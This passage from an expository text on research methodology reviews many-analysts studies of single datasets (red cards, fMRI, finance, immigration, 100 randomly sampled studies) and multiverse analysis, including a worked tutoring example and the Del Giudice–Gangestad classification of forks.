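Four of the six intervals that miss the median are implausibly narrow, spanning 0.04 or less, while most other teams' intervals from the same data were about ten times as wide. Three of the four teams with narrow intervals had treated every row as independent. The other two intervals came from Teams 17 and 18, which used Bayesian models and reported odds ratios of 0.96 and 1.10, so these two teams did differ from the majority.

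Overlapping confidence intervals are weaker evidence of agreement here than they would be for separate studies. A confidence interval accounts for sampling variation, but all the teams had the same sample, so any difference between their estimates comes from their analyses, even if the intervals overlap almost completely. The overlap shows that the differences are mostly modest compared with the uncertainty each team reported.

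Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, measured these differences while pooling the 29 results. An ordinary meta-analysis would treat the results as 29 independent studies and give an odds ratio of 1.27, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.35. That interval is too narrow because the teams all analyzed the same data. Their method gives each team a fraction of the weight, so the data count only once. It gave an odds ratio of 1.24, with a wider interval from 1.11 to 1.39.

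They estimated the standard deviation between analyses at 0.13 on the logarithmic scale. If the results are normally distributed on that scale, about two-thirds of analyses would give an odds ratio between 1.09 and 1.41. The size of the effect would vary meaningfully between analyses, but almost all of them would give an odds ratio above 1. The four very narrow intervals probably increase the estimated standard deviation, because the calculation uses each team's standard error as reported.

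### One question or four

Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid, even among experts with honest intentions. They distinguished it from p-hacking and forking paths, because teams that had registered their analysis plans before seeing the data could still have chosen different plans. Readers usually take the study to show that the answer to a research question depends heavily on who analyses the data.

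The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl challenged this reading in 2021. They argued that the teams had disagreed largely because the question was ambiguous. From the teams' reports, they identified at least four interpretations:

- Some teams wanted to know whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards, whatever the reason. This calls for a simple comparison with no covariates.
- Most wanted to know whether referees discriminate, meaning whether a dark-skinned player gets more red cards than an otherwise similar light-skinned player. This calls for adjustment for position and other relevant differences.
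- Some tried to predict red cards as well as possible and then checked whether skin tone was among the useful predictors.
- Others explored the data with unusual methods, partly to add variety to the project.

Kummerfeld and Jones quote emails between the teams that support the first two readings. One team assumed that the real question was whether players get red cards "solely because they have darker skin". Another used no covariates and refused to add any, because for a descriptive claim it did not matter why a player got more cards, even if the reason was simply that he was a tall, heavy defender.

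Suppose dark-skinned players were more often defenders, and defenders of any skin tone received more red cards. A simple comparison would show a gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, while a comparison within each position might show none. Both results would be correct, but they would have different estimands, like the tutoring estimates for signing up and for attending, so more data would not make them converge. A reader who saw only the two odds ratios would think the analysts disagreed about the facts.

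The interpretation also determines which covariates are acceptable. Six teams adjusted for the number of goals a player had scored. Goals may help predict red cards, but a red card may also reduce a player's goals, because a player who is sent off and then suspended has less time to score. Auspurg and Brüderl therefore excluded goals from any estimate of discrimination.

They then defined the question as one about discrimination and reanalysed the data. They converted the rows into 371,813 single appearances by 1,551 players and fitted logistic regressions with clustered standard errors. Age, height and weight could each be left out, entered as a straight line or entered as a curve. Position could be left out or have 5 or 12 categories. The model could include club, country or neither, with or without the player's share of victories. These choices gave 3⁵ × 2, or 486, specifications.

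| | Estimates | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams in the original study | 29 | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| Teams that clearly studied discrimination | 10 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| Auspurg and Brüderl's reanalysis | 486 | 1.28 | 0.06 |

All 486 odds ratios were above 1. Of the analytic choices, adjusting for club had the most influence, lowering the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. Club was one of the variables the teams had argued about. Auspurg and Brüderl also cite a reanalysis by Young and Stewart, which allowed many more forms of model and produced a similar distribution.

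The fall in standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.06 overstates the effect of a clear question. Without the two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, the standard deviation of the original results is already about 0.18. The reanalysis also fixed several choices that the teams had made themselves, including the type of model and the treatment of repeated players. The ten teams that clearly studied discrimination are a fairer comparison because they made all their own choices. Their standard deviation was 0.10. But Auspurg and Brüderl could not confidently classify the other teams, most of which had never stated a precise question.

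Their 486 specifications included models with no covariates, which answer the descriptive question, and the estimates from these models also fell within the narrow range. This suggests that the choice between the first two interpretations made little difference in this dataset. If so, confusion between description and discrimination cannot explain much of the original spread. More of it probably came from unusual methods and from covariates, such as goals, that the reanalysis excluded. The ambiguity would have mattered more in data where skin tone was closely tied to position.

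The proportion of significant results also barely changed, from 69 per cent in the original study to 68 per cent in the reanalysis. Although the analyses addressed the same question and produced similar estimates, about a third were not significant. This happened because the effect was small enough for modest changes in an estimate or its standard error to determine whether a result was significant.

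One could reply that turning an ordinary-language question into a statistical one is part of a researcher's job. Silberzahn and colleagues had described the variation partly in these terms, and thought their question was clear compared with many others. Auspurg and Brüderl grant that many published papers also leave the estimand vague, but argue that a normal paper would at least indicate whether its aim was descriptive or causal. They also argue that peer review would have removed some of the strangest models, whereas the teams in the red-card study could ignore their reviewers.

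Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, take the criticism further. They think that many analysts lack the ability to state an estimand precisely and choose a model that can identify it, and that many-analysts studies expose this weakness while ordinary papers conceal it. They recommend using each fitted model to calculate the same quantity, on the same scale, to see whether the estimates still differ. Later projects have faced the same problem. The analysts' different estimands seem to explain some of the disagreement in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI analysts the soccer data with the estimand fixed in advance, so that their estimates would be comparable.

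### Whether the effect is bias

Close agreement among analyses does not show that referees are biased, because all the analysts may be missing the same variable, as Leamer warned about economic data. The soccer data did not include minutes played, and players who spent longer on the field had more time to be sent off. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an unmeasured factor would make their estimate non-significant if, after adjustment for the other variables, it had a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards. They thought such a factor fairly likely to exist. They also found that players with darker skin received fewer yellow cards, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias among referees.

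The analysts in the original study were cautious too. In the final survey, they rated possible conclusions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that referee bias probably caused the effect averaged 3.37. The highest-rated conclusion, averaging 5.32, was that the effect was positive but its cause was unknown.

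## Many-analysts studies in other fields

The red-card study tested one question on one dataset, so its results could have been specific to that question or dataset. Researchers have since repeated the design with brain scans, market prices and opinion surveys, using more teams and keeping more detailed records of what each team did. In April 2026, a larger project applied the design to 100 randomly selected published studies.

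### Similar brain maps, different verdicts

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels, as an indirect sign of neural activity. Before testing anything, an analyst has to correct for head movement, line up the brains of different people, decide how much to smooth the image by averaging neighbouring voxels, and fit a statistical model to every voxel. The analyst can do each step in several ways, so an fMRI study usually has far more possible analysis paths than the school example.

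Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected a series of gambles, each with an even chance of winning one amount of money or losing another. All but one of the teams had published fMRI research. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region, and report whether the data supported each one. They used their laboratories' usual methods and criteria, and no two teams ran the same analysis.

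| Hypotheses | Teams reporting a significant result | Supported when the organisers pooled the teams' maps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | Yes |
| 2, 4 and 6 | between 21% and 37% | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | between 21% and 37% | No |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 6% | No |

On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50 per cent in an even split. Disagreement varied widely between hypotheses. Two teams picked at random would disagree almost half the time on hypothesis 1, to which 37 per cent of teams answered yes, but about one time in nine on hypotheses 7 to 9.

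Before a team analysing fMRI data answers yes or no to a hypothesis, it has a statistical map, which gives each voxel a score for how strongly its activity is related to the feature of the gamble under test. The team then sets a threshold, ignores every score below it and checks whether anything is left in the region named in the hypothesis. The organisers could compare 64 teams' maps from before this cut. Across all pairs of teams, the average correlation between maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis. But each hypothesis had a large cluster of teams with much more similar maps, where the average was between 0.44 and 0.85. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report in their supplement that 32 teams had correlations above 0.7 with the average pattern, while only three had correlations below 0.2. Teams with similar maps still gave different answers. In one cluster for hypothesis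 1, 38 per cent said yes and the rest said no.

After thresholding, the similarity between the teams' maps almost disappeared. For every hypothesis, the number of voxels that teams counted as active ranged from zero to tens of thousands. One reason is that correlation is unaffected by overall scale. If all of one team's scores are 20 per cent lower than another's, their maps correlate perfectly, but a threshold of 3.1 keeps a peak of 3.5 on one map and removes the same peak, at 2.8, from the other.

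The organisers suspected that the teams had also differed in how they set the threshold and drew the boundaries of each region. When the organisers applied one threshold rule and one set of boundaries to every team's maps, the verdicts still varied about as much as before, because modest differences from earlier steps were enough to change them. For example, smoother maps were more likely to give a significant result. Yet the amount of smoothing that a team deliberately applied did not significantly predict its verdicts, which suggests that other steps, such as the treatment of head movement, had also smoothed the maps.

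Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' maps in a meta-analysis that accounted for their use of the same data, and found support for hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6. Most teams had answered no to three of those four. Of the five hypotheses in the middle of the table, hypothesis 2 had the fewest yes answers and hypothesis 1 the most, yet the pooled maps supported hypothesis 2 and not hypothesis 1. Counting answers treats a team that narrowly missed the threshold like a team that found nothing, whereas pooling the maps keeps the near misses. Pooling would also keep any bias that the teams shared, so it summarizes their work better but does not necessarily give the right answer about the brain.

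Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams produced maps with the opposite pattern to those in the main cluster. Four of them had not properly separated the brain's response to the size of a possible gain from its response to the task itself. Two others had included variables that overlapped with the gain, which changed the meaning of the result. These errors explain the most deviant maps, but not why teams within the main cluster disagreed.

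For every hypothesis, including the three that nearly all teams rejected, at least four teams got a significant result. A researcher who wanted a significant result for any of the nine could therefore have copied a method that one of the teams had chosen in good faith.

Researchers in the field had expected many more positive results. Before the results were public, the organisers opened betting markets on the share of teams that would report a significant finding for each hypothesis. Traders who had analysed the data themselves predicted 60 per cent on average and outsiders predicted 69 per cent, but the true average was about 28 per cent. The traders from the analysis teams were too optimistic about nearly every hypothesis, though they ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96 between the predicted and actual shares.

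Brain imaging doesn't always produce this much disagreement. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar project on a technique that measures blood oxygen with near-infrared light. At least 80 per cent of the research groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about group averages, while the fMRI teams reached that level on four of nine.

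### Nonstandard errors in finance

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, asked teams for numbers rather than the yes-or-no answers required of the brain-imaging teams, so they could compare the disagreement between analysts with ordinary sampling error. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied 17 years of trading records for futures on the EuroStoxx 50, a European share index. The organisers recruited 164 teams to test six hypotheses about trends in this market, and 34 other researchers to evaluate the resulting papers. They estimated the total effort at about 27 years of work.

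For each hypothesis, teams had to estimate an average yearly percentage change. One hypothesis was "Market efficiency has not changed over time." In this field, a market is more efficient the more closely its prices follow a random walk, in which past movements don't help predict the next one. A team had to choose a measure of efficiency, decide how often to sample prices, such as every second or every day, and define an outlier. Unlike some of the red-card teams, these teams all estimated a trend in the same units, but two measures of efficiency can still have different estimands.

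Standard errors measure only the variation between samples. Menkveld and colleagues use the term "nonstandard error" for the variation between analysts who use the same sample, because it arises where there is no standard way to do the analysis. They measure it as the interquartile range, the distance between the estimate a quarter of the way up the ordered list of estimates and the one three-quarters of the way up. This range does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. In the red-card study, for example, the nonstandard error of the odds ratios was about 0.18, and it would have been the same if the highest estimate had been 29 instead of 2.93.

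For market efficiency, the median estimate was a fall of 1.1 per cent a year. The nonstandard error, which is the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, was 6.7 percentage points, and the median standard error was 2.5 points. The interquartile range of a normal distribution is 1.35 standard deviations, so sampling error alone would give a range of 1.35 × 2.5, or 3.4 points. On this hypothesis, the spread between analysts was therefore about twice what sampling error would produce, although the organisers describe the two sources of uncertainty as similar in size. A paper by a single team would have reported only the sampling error.

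The estimates also had long tails. The middle 80 per cent of them covered 27.3 points, compared with about 13 for a normal distribution with the same interquartile range.

Some of this spread is still a form of sampling error. Two analysis paths that would give the same answer in an infinite dataset can give different answers in a finite one, because chance features of the sample affect each path differently. Menkveld and colleagues therefore tested whether the teams' paths led to different underlying values, and concluded that they did for all six hypotheses. Like Leamer's *M*, these differences would remain however much data the teams had.

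The nonstandard error was smaller among better papers. It was 33 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in the evaluators' rating of a paper, and 25 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in how well others could reproduce the results from the team's code. The team's credentials made almost no difference. Kummerfeld and Jones had found a similar link between ratings and the spread of estimates in the red-card study.

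Feedback also reduced the variation between teams. Over four stages, they could learn from their peers and revise their estimates, and by the end the nonstandard error had fallen by about 47 per cent, although no single stage made a significant difference. A fall of that size would take the 6.7 points for market efficiency down to about 3.6, close to what sampling error alone would give. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each team had made an equally good choice and would defend it. But teams can also converge by imitating one another, so closer agreement doesn't prove that the final estimates were nearer the truth. Menkveld and colleagues regard the variation as erratic rather than erroneous because, in their view, no path is right in an absolute sense.

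The participants underestimated how much their results would differ. They had worked on the data for about two months, so a reader who has only the published paper is unlikely to guess better. Researchers have since run the same finance task with AI analysts, and repeating a study this way takes much less than 27 years of work.

### The unexplained spread in the immigration study

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams, with 161 researchers, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, an old question in political economy. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser, for example, had proposed that ethnic diversity from immigration explains why social security systems differ between North America and Europe. Breznau and colleagues recorded every step they could identify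 in each team's work, hoping to trace the differences in results to particular choices.

The teams received survey answers from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. Six questions covered the government's role in providing services such as health care and support in old age. The organisers added the share of immigrants in each country's population and the yearly change in that share. Each team first reproduced some results from an earlier paper, then designed its own models and submitted a plan before running them. The organisers promised authorship to everyone who finished, whatever the result, to remove any incentive to find something striking.

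Of the 73 teams, 71 produced numerical results, from a total of 1,253 models. After weighting so that each team counted equally, slightly more than half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero. About a quarter were significant and negative, as the hypothesis predicted, and 17 per cent were significant and positive. The teams also stated conclusions in words, 89 in total because 16 teams drew a separate conclusion for each measure of immigration. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these conclusions, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that these data could not test it.

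The organisers identified 166 decisions behind the models, such as which survey question to use and how to treat countries, along with characteristics of the teams. They kept the 107 decisions that at least three teams shared and used regressions to see how much of the variation in the estimates these decisions and the team characteristics could explain. The regressions left 95.2 per cent of the total variance unexplained. Research design accounted for 2.6 per cent, and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2 per cent.

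The paper also gives a figure of 82.4 per cent, which covers only the differences between teams and is therefore more relevant to why two teams disagree. The first figure covers the total variance, which also includes differences between a team's own models. A typical team submitted at least a dozen models, one for each pairing of a survey question with a measure of immigration.

Breznau and colleagues concluded that they had found a "hidden universe" of small, idiosyncratic decisions, but their own benchmark gives a reason for caution. They simulated 2,304 models by combining 23 known decisions, and regressions on those decisions explained only about 16 per cent of the variance. The simulated models contained no hidden decisions, so the other 84 per cent must come from the way the known decisions combine. Adjusting for one variable may raise the estimate in one group of countries and lower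 it in another, and a regression that treats each decision separately will miss this. The organisers did test many combinations, but with 71 teams they could include only a few at a time. The unexplained 95 per cent therefore measures how hard the spread is to predict from a list of choices, not how much of it came from choices nobody recorded.

The teams also learned less here than in finance. They could revise their models after seeing one another's results, but none did so voluntarily. The only teams that made revisions were those whose results the organisers could not reproduce, either because of coding mistakes or because the code did not match the team's intended model.

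### Whether analysts found what they believed

Researchers hold political views on immigration, so the organisers had asked about these beforehand. They also asked each researcher whether the hypothesis was likely to be true. They then compared teams that scored above and below the average on each measure. Attitudes to immigration, belief in the hypothesis and statistical expertise were not significantly associated with a team's average estimate or with the spread of its estimates. Breznau and colleagues took this as a sign that scientists' beliefs may matter less than people fear once the usual rewards for striking results are gone. The red-card study had produced a similar result.

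The economist George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the immigration data and reached a different conclusion in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They found that analysts' views on immigration policy predicted both the models they chose and the results they got. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate that it had a more positive effect on support for social programmes than teams that opposed it did.

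The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because a factor that explains little of the variance can still produce a noticeable difference in averages. If the teams fell into two equal camps, and camp membership explained 1.2 per cent of the variance in the estimates, the camps' averages would still differ by about 0.22 standard deviations. That difference would hardly help anyone predict an individual estimate, but it would shift the overall findings of a literature if one camp wrote most of the papers.

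The order in which Breznau and colleagues added variables to their original regressions also matters. They added the design of the research first and the characteristics of the researchers last. If views affect results by leading analysts to choose particular models, as Borjas and Breznau propose, this order will attribute the effect of those views to the model choices.

This does not apply to the simple comparison of estimates with attitudes, which also detected no effect but could easily have missed a modest one. With 71 teams, a true correlation of 0.2 would fail to reach significance more often than not. A split at the average also puts people with mild opinions in the same group as people with strong ones, which would dilute any effect that came mainly from the strongly committed.

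Borjas and Breznau's result is therefore plausible, and the original report does not rule it out. It is weaker evidence that ideology caused the differences, because nobody assigned the analysts their opinions, and people who disagree about immigration may also have trained in disciplines with different modelling habits. There are also many defensible ways to analyse whether ideology affected the results, and the two papers reached different answers from the same 1,253 estimates. AI analysts allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can assign them a belief at random, as later studies with these immigration data have done.

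### Small differences and mistakes

Mathur and colleagues (2023) argued that the disagreement in the immigration study matters less than its organisers suggest, even if one accepts all these numbers. The teams varied in whether their results were significant, they observed, but the estimated effects were consistently small. On this reading, most teams found that immigration makes little difference to support for social policies, and their results fell on either side of a significance threshold.

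The original report supports this up to a point. Its main graph shows how much support for social policies changes when immigration rises by one standard deviation. The graph's scale changes at 0.05 standard deviations in each direction, which is a tiny effect, to fit the more extreme estimates. The verdicts "support" and "reject" were also less opposed than they sound. Breznau and colleagues acknowledge that a team that rejected the hypothesis had generally found no clear effect, not necessarily evidence against one. As in the red card study, teams with nearly the same estimate could therefore reach different verdicts.

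The organisers can still reasonably answer that the teams' conclusions differed. Researchers publish a paper with a conclusion, not 1,253 estimates side by side. A policymaker who read one of these teams' papers could have read that immigration erodes support for the welfare state, that it does not, or that nobody can tell from these surveys. If the effects are all small, then the 23 conclusions supporting the hypothesis misled readers on an important point, even though the coefficients behind them were close to everyone else's. The teams also differed in more than whether their estimates crossed one threshold, since about 17 per cent of the estimates were significant in the opposite direction from the hypothesis.

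The other sceptical argument is that much of the spread comes from errors rather than analytic flexibility. Kummerfeld and Jones argue that avoidable pitfalls have contributed to the variability in many-analysts studies generally. Every study so far contains some evidence for this, including the reversed brain maps, the coding mistakes in the immigration models, and the finance results that varied less when others could reproduce them. Errors seem to explain the extreme results better than the ordinary ones. A large disagreement remained after the organisers checked the immigration teams' code and corrected the mistakes.

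### One hundred studies drawn at random

None of these projects can show how often published findings depend on the analyst, because each used a hand-picked dataset. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, point out that organisers may pick topics on which researchers have no agreed method, or set out to demonstrate that choices matter. The results could then be close to a worst case. Recruiting more teams doesn't solve this, since 164 teams measure disagreement over one dataset more precisely than 29 would, but don't measure it for any other dataset. Sampling studies at random does solve it, because the selection doesn't depend on how much analysts would disagree about a study.

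Aczel and colleagues took their sample from SCORE, a research programme that the American defence agency DARPA funded to study the reliability of published science. SCORE had randomly drawn 600 articles from about 30,000 that 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, in fields such as economics, psychology, political science and criminology. From those 600, the team selected 100 with available data and a claim that matched a single statistical test. All the original tests had given significant results.

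At least five analysts independently examined each claim, and 457 people carried out 504 reanalyses between them. They chose studies that suited their expertise and received the data and the original article. They first analysed the data however they thought best and said whether the evidence supported the claim. They then produced one statistic that the organisers could compare with the original result.

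For this comparison, the organisers converted results into Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. They had decided in advance to count two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05, which is 0.75 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Measure of agreement with the original study | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses with an effect within 0.05 of the original | 34% of 396 |
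| Reanalyses with an effect within 0.20 of the original | 57% of 396 |
| Studies in which every reanalysis was within 0.05 | 5 of 95 |
| Studies in which every reanalysis was within 0.20 | 22 of 95 |
| Reanalyses that reached the same conclusion | 74% of 504 |
| Studies in which every reanalysis reached the same conclusion | 34 of 100 |
| Studies in which more than half did | 80 of 100 |

Of the 504 reanalyses, 24 per cent departed from the original conclusion by finding no effect or an inconclusive result, and only 2 per cent (11) did so by finding an effect in the opposite direction. Another analyst would therefore be unlikely to reverse the finding of a typical paper in these fields, but there is a substantial chance that they would not reproduce it.

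The band of 0.05 is strict. In an experiment with 100 people in each of two groups, the standard error of d is about 0.14, so a reanalysis could fall well outside the band and still be well within the uncertainty that the original paper reported. The wider band is a fairer test, and its result is more worrying because 43 per cent of reanalyses fell outside it, even though a reanalysis could differ from the median original effect of 0.43 by almost half and still count as a match.

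The number of studies with unanimous agreement, 34 in 100, depends on how many analysts looked at each one. With ten analysts per claim, it would probably have been lower. If every reanalysis had the same 74 per cent chance of agreeing with the original, five analysts would all agree in about 22 studies (0.74⁵). The higher actual figure suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis while others are fragile. Because the 100 studies are a sample, the figure for all eligible studies could plausibly be anywhere between about 25 and 44 per cent.

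Nearly half of the claims from experiments had every analyst's agreement, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. One would expect this if random assignment removes some of the forks, as a lottery for tutoring places would have done. Neither larger samples nor the analysts' self-rated expertise made a visible difference, though most analysts rated themselves highly.

Peer evaluators judged whether a subset of the analyses were acceptable. Those they rated as medium quality agreed with the original conclusions somewhat more often than those they rated as high quality. Aczel and colleagues say this agrees with the finance study, in which quality ratings did not explain the results. The published finance paper supports this comparison less well, since its better-rated papers had a clearly smaller spread. Aczel and colleagues also concede that some of the differences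 may come from weaknesses in the reanalyses or in the originals.

The sample has biases, several of which probably make the literature look more robust than it is. The organisers dropped papers if their data were unavailable, if SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce their results, or if their claims were too ambiguous to match with one test. The last rule removed many of the vague questions that had caused trouble in the red-card study. The analysts had also read the original article, which may have drawn them towards its methods, though some may have wanted to find something new.

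In the Max Planck Society's *Analytical method has impact on the findings*, Balázs Aczél says that "These results do not call into question the credibility of earlier research" and that they show how a single analysis understates the uncertainty. That is generous to the earlier research, because the reanalyses produced smaller effects on the whole. Their average d was 0.49, compared with 0.73 in the original papers, and their median was 0.35, compared with 0.43. A lucky first sample can explain why a new experiment finds a smaller effect than an old one, but it cannot explain this drop, because the reanalyses used the same samples as the original papers.

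Aczel and colleagues leave open whether the original authors leaned towards large effects or the reanalysts towards small ones. Even if the original authors had not p-hacked and each had run only one analysis, journals that mostly accepted significant results would have published too many analyses that happened to give large estimates. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce or remove the gap between original and repeated analyses, but to do little to reduce disagreement among the reanalysts.

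## Multiverse analysis

A many-analysts study covers only the paths that its teams happen to choose. A single team can cover many more paths by listing the defensible choices itself, running every combination and reporting all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, gave this method its name. Gelman was one of the authors. The procedure has five steps:

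1. List the forks between the raw data and the result.
2. List the defensible options at each fork.
3. Combine the options in every possible way, and remove combinations that contradict themselves.
4. Run the analysis on every remaining path.
5. Display all the results, with the choices behind each one.

Steegen and her co-authors varied only the data processing, such as exclusions and variable coding, and kept the statistical test fixed. Researchers can also vary the model instead, or vary both.

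### The fertility study

Their example was the fertility and voting study that Gelman and Loken had compared with the one on red and pink clothing. Kristina Durante and two colleagues had surveyed 275 women about their religiosity, then surveyed another 502 and added questions on politics. They reported that single women were less religious at the fertile point of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. In the second survey, they found the same kind of split in social attitudes and in the choice between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney.

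Steegen and colleagues identified five forks. Where possible, they took the options for each from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, so the original researchers would probably have accepted those choices.

| Fork | Options |
|---|---|
| Which cycle days count as high and low fertility | 5, such as days 7–14 against 17–25, or days 9–17 against all others |
| How to estimate the start of the next period | 3 (2 in the first survey) |
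| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women unsure of their dates | 2 |

Relationship status is a fork because one answer on the questionnaire was "dating or involved with only one partner". Researchers could count a woman who ticked it as single or as in a relationship, or exclude her from the analysis.

For the second survey, the options give 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations, but 60 of these are inconsistent. For example, a path might use the cycle length a woman reported to estimate her next period, but a length calculated from her dates to decide whether her cycle was regular. Removing the inconsistent combinations leaves 210 paths. The first survey had 180 combinations and 120 consistent paths.

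| Outcome | Original p-value | Paths | Significant paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | 0.012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second survey | 0.004 | 210 | 42% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting | 0.004 | 210 | 46% |
| Donations to a candidate | 0.002 | 210 | 57% |
| Economic attitudes | not significant | 210 | 8% |

In the first survey, only seven of the 120 paths gave a significant result, and the published analysis was one of them. The other p-values were spread across the range from 0.05 to 1. Steegen and colleagues judged the published finding too fragile to take seriously. The share of significant paths is only descriptive, because all the paths use data from the same women. Testing whether the results as a whole go beyond chance requires specification-curve analysis.

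For the four outcomes in the middle of the table, roughly half the paths were significant, so the conclusion depends on which options a reader finds convincing. Steegen and colleagues therefore printed every p-value in a grid. For religiosity in the second survey, two forks largely determined whether a path was significant. When women who ticked the ambiguous answer counted as being in a relationship, most paths were not significant. Otherwise, the result depended largely on which cycle days counted as fertile. The exclusion rules hardly mattered. For voting and donations, Steegen and colleagues found no clear pattern, and every fork seemed able to change whether the result was significant.

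They advise researchers in this position to reduce the number of defensible options, which they call deflating the multiverse. A clearer question about relationships would have cut the two sets to 40 and 70 paths, and a hormone test could replace the guesswork about fertile days. Preregistration does not help with this, because readers still see the result of only one path and not the other 209.

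### A grid worked by hand

The school example shows how to find the fork that most affects a result. Suppose the analyst considers three ways to treat the ten poor attenders, two outcomes (passing and the mark) and two covariate sets (none, or last year's mark). This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths. Because passes and marks have different units, the table gives each estimate divided by its standard error. A value above 1.96 is significant. The first column of results comes from the earlier calculation, and the other columns are invented.

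| The ten poor attenders | Pass, no covariates | Mark, no covariates | Pass, adjusted | Mark, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as tutored | 1.76 | 1.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Leave out | 2.04 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Count as untutored | 2.18 | 2.35 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

Four of the twelve paths are significant. To find out why, the analyst compares pairs of paths that differ at only one fork:

- Adjusting for last year's mark lowers the value in all six pairs, by between 0.91 and 1.20.
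- Counting the poor attenders as untutored instead of tutored raises it in all four pairs, by between 0.40 and 0.50.
- Switching from passes to marks changes it by at most 0.17, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards.

The covariates therefore matter most. This is easy to see here because each choice has a similar effect whatever the others are. In a larger grid, the choices may interact so strongly that no single one explains the results, as with voting in the fertility study.

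The school cannot use the grid to decide whether to adjust for earlier marks. But if the pupils who signed up already had better marks, the six unadjusted paths are biased, because they count that advantage as an effect of the tutoring. The fair summary of the same data is then that none of the six adjusted paths is significant, rather than that four of all twelve are.

### Which options belong in the set

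In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to ask whether each option would be defensible as the only analysis in a paper, and whether it is equivalent to the alternatives, so that choosing between them is arbitrary. They also recommend checking whole paths, since two reasonable options can make a bad combination. For example, a strict rule for removing outliers may be fine in general, but not in a small sample to which the analyst then fits a complex model.

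The question about equivalence comes from Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. They give three reasons why options may not be equivalent. One measure may be more accurate than another, two analyses may estimate different effects, or one analysis may have less power or precision. They then sort forks into three types:

- **Type E (equivalent):** There is good reason to expect the options to perform about equally well, so all of them belong in one multiverse.
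- **Type N (not equivalent):** Theory or evidence favours some options over others. The worse ones should stay out, or go into a separate analysis.
- **Type U (uncertain):** Researchers cannot tell whether the options are equivalent, or suspect that they are not but don't know which is better. The analyst should explore each option separately instead of pooling the results.

Under this scheme, covariates are often a Type N fork, because adding one can remove bias, add bias or change the estimand. Auspurg and Brüderl made such a judgment when they left goals out of their 486 red-card specifications.

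The scheme would shrink the school's grid. Adjusting for last year's mark is better than not adjusting, so the six unadjusted paths would be removed. The three treatments of the poor attenders have different estimands, so they belong in separate sets. If the school wants to know the effect of signing up, only two paths are left, one for passes and one for marks. A strict reader could also remove the path for passes, because passes discard information and usually give less power, and this would leave a single analysis.

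Del Giudice and Gangestad would accept a small set of paths. They argue that six well-justified paths are better than hundreds of mixed quality, and that it makes little sense to include an option one would have dismissed beforehand as inferior. Steegen and colleagues want a multiverse to contain all plausible options, including those that some researchers consider second best, and would exclude alternatives only when one choice is clearly the most appropriate. The two papers agree about obvious mistakes but disagree about options that one expert finds inferior and another finds acceptable. Those options also made the many-analysts teams differ.

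Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses*, partly resolve this by basing the choice of options on the purpose of the multiverse. To test whether an effect is robust, a researcher should include only options that are as equivalent as possible. To find the conditions under which an effect disappears, or to show what a field's usual methods would have produced, the researcher may also want non-equivalent or even poor options. Problems arise when a researcher builds a broad exploratory set and then interprets it as a test of robustness.

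### How poor options can hide an effect

Paths with at least one poor choice can quickly outnumber those with none. If five forks have two options each, and one option at each fork is clearly better, only one path in 32 contains all the better options. With three options per fork, one of them clearly the best, it is one in 243.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the result with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation caused depression. The true direct effect was an increase of 0.20 standard deviations in depression for each standard deviation of inflammation. Four blood markers measured inflammation, three of them moderately well and the fourth badly. The data also included age, pain, fatigue and a genetic risk factor.

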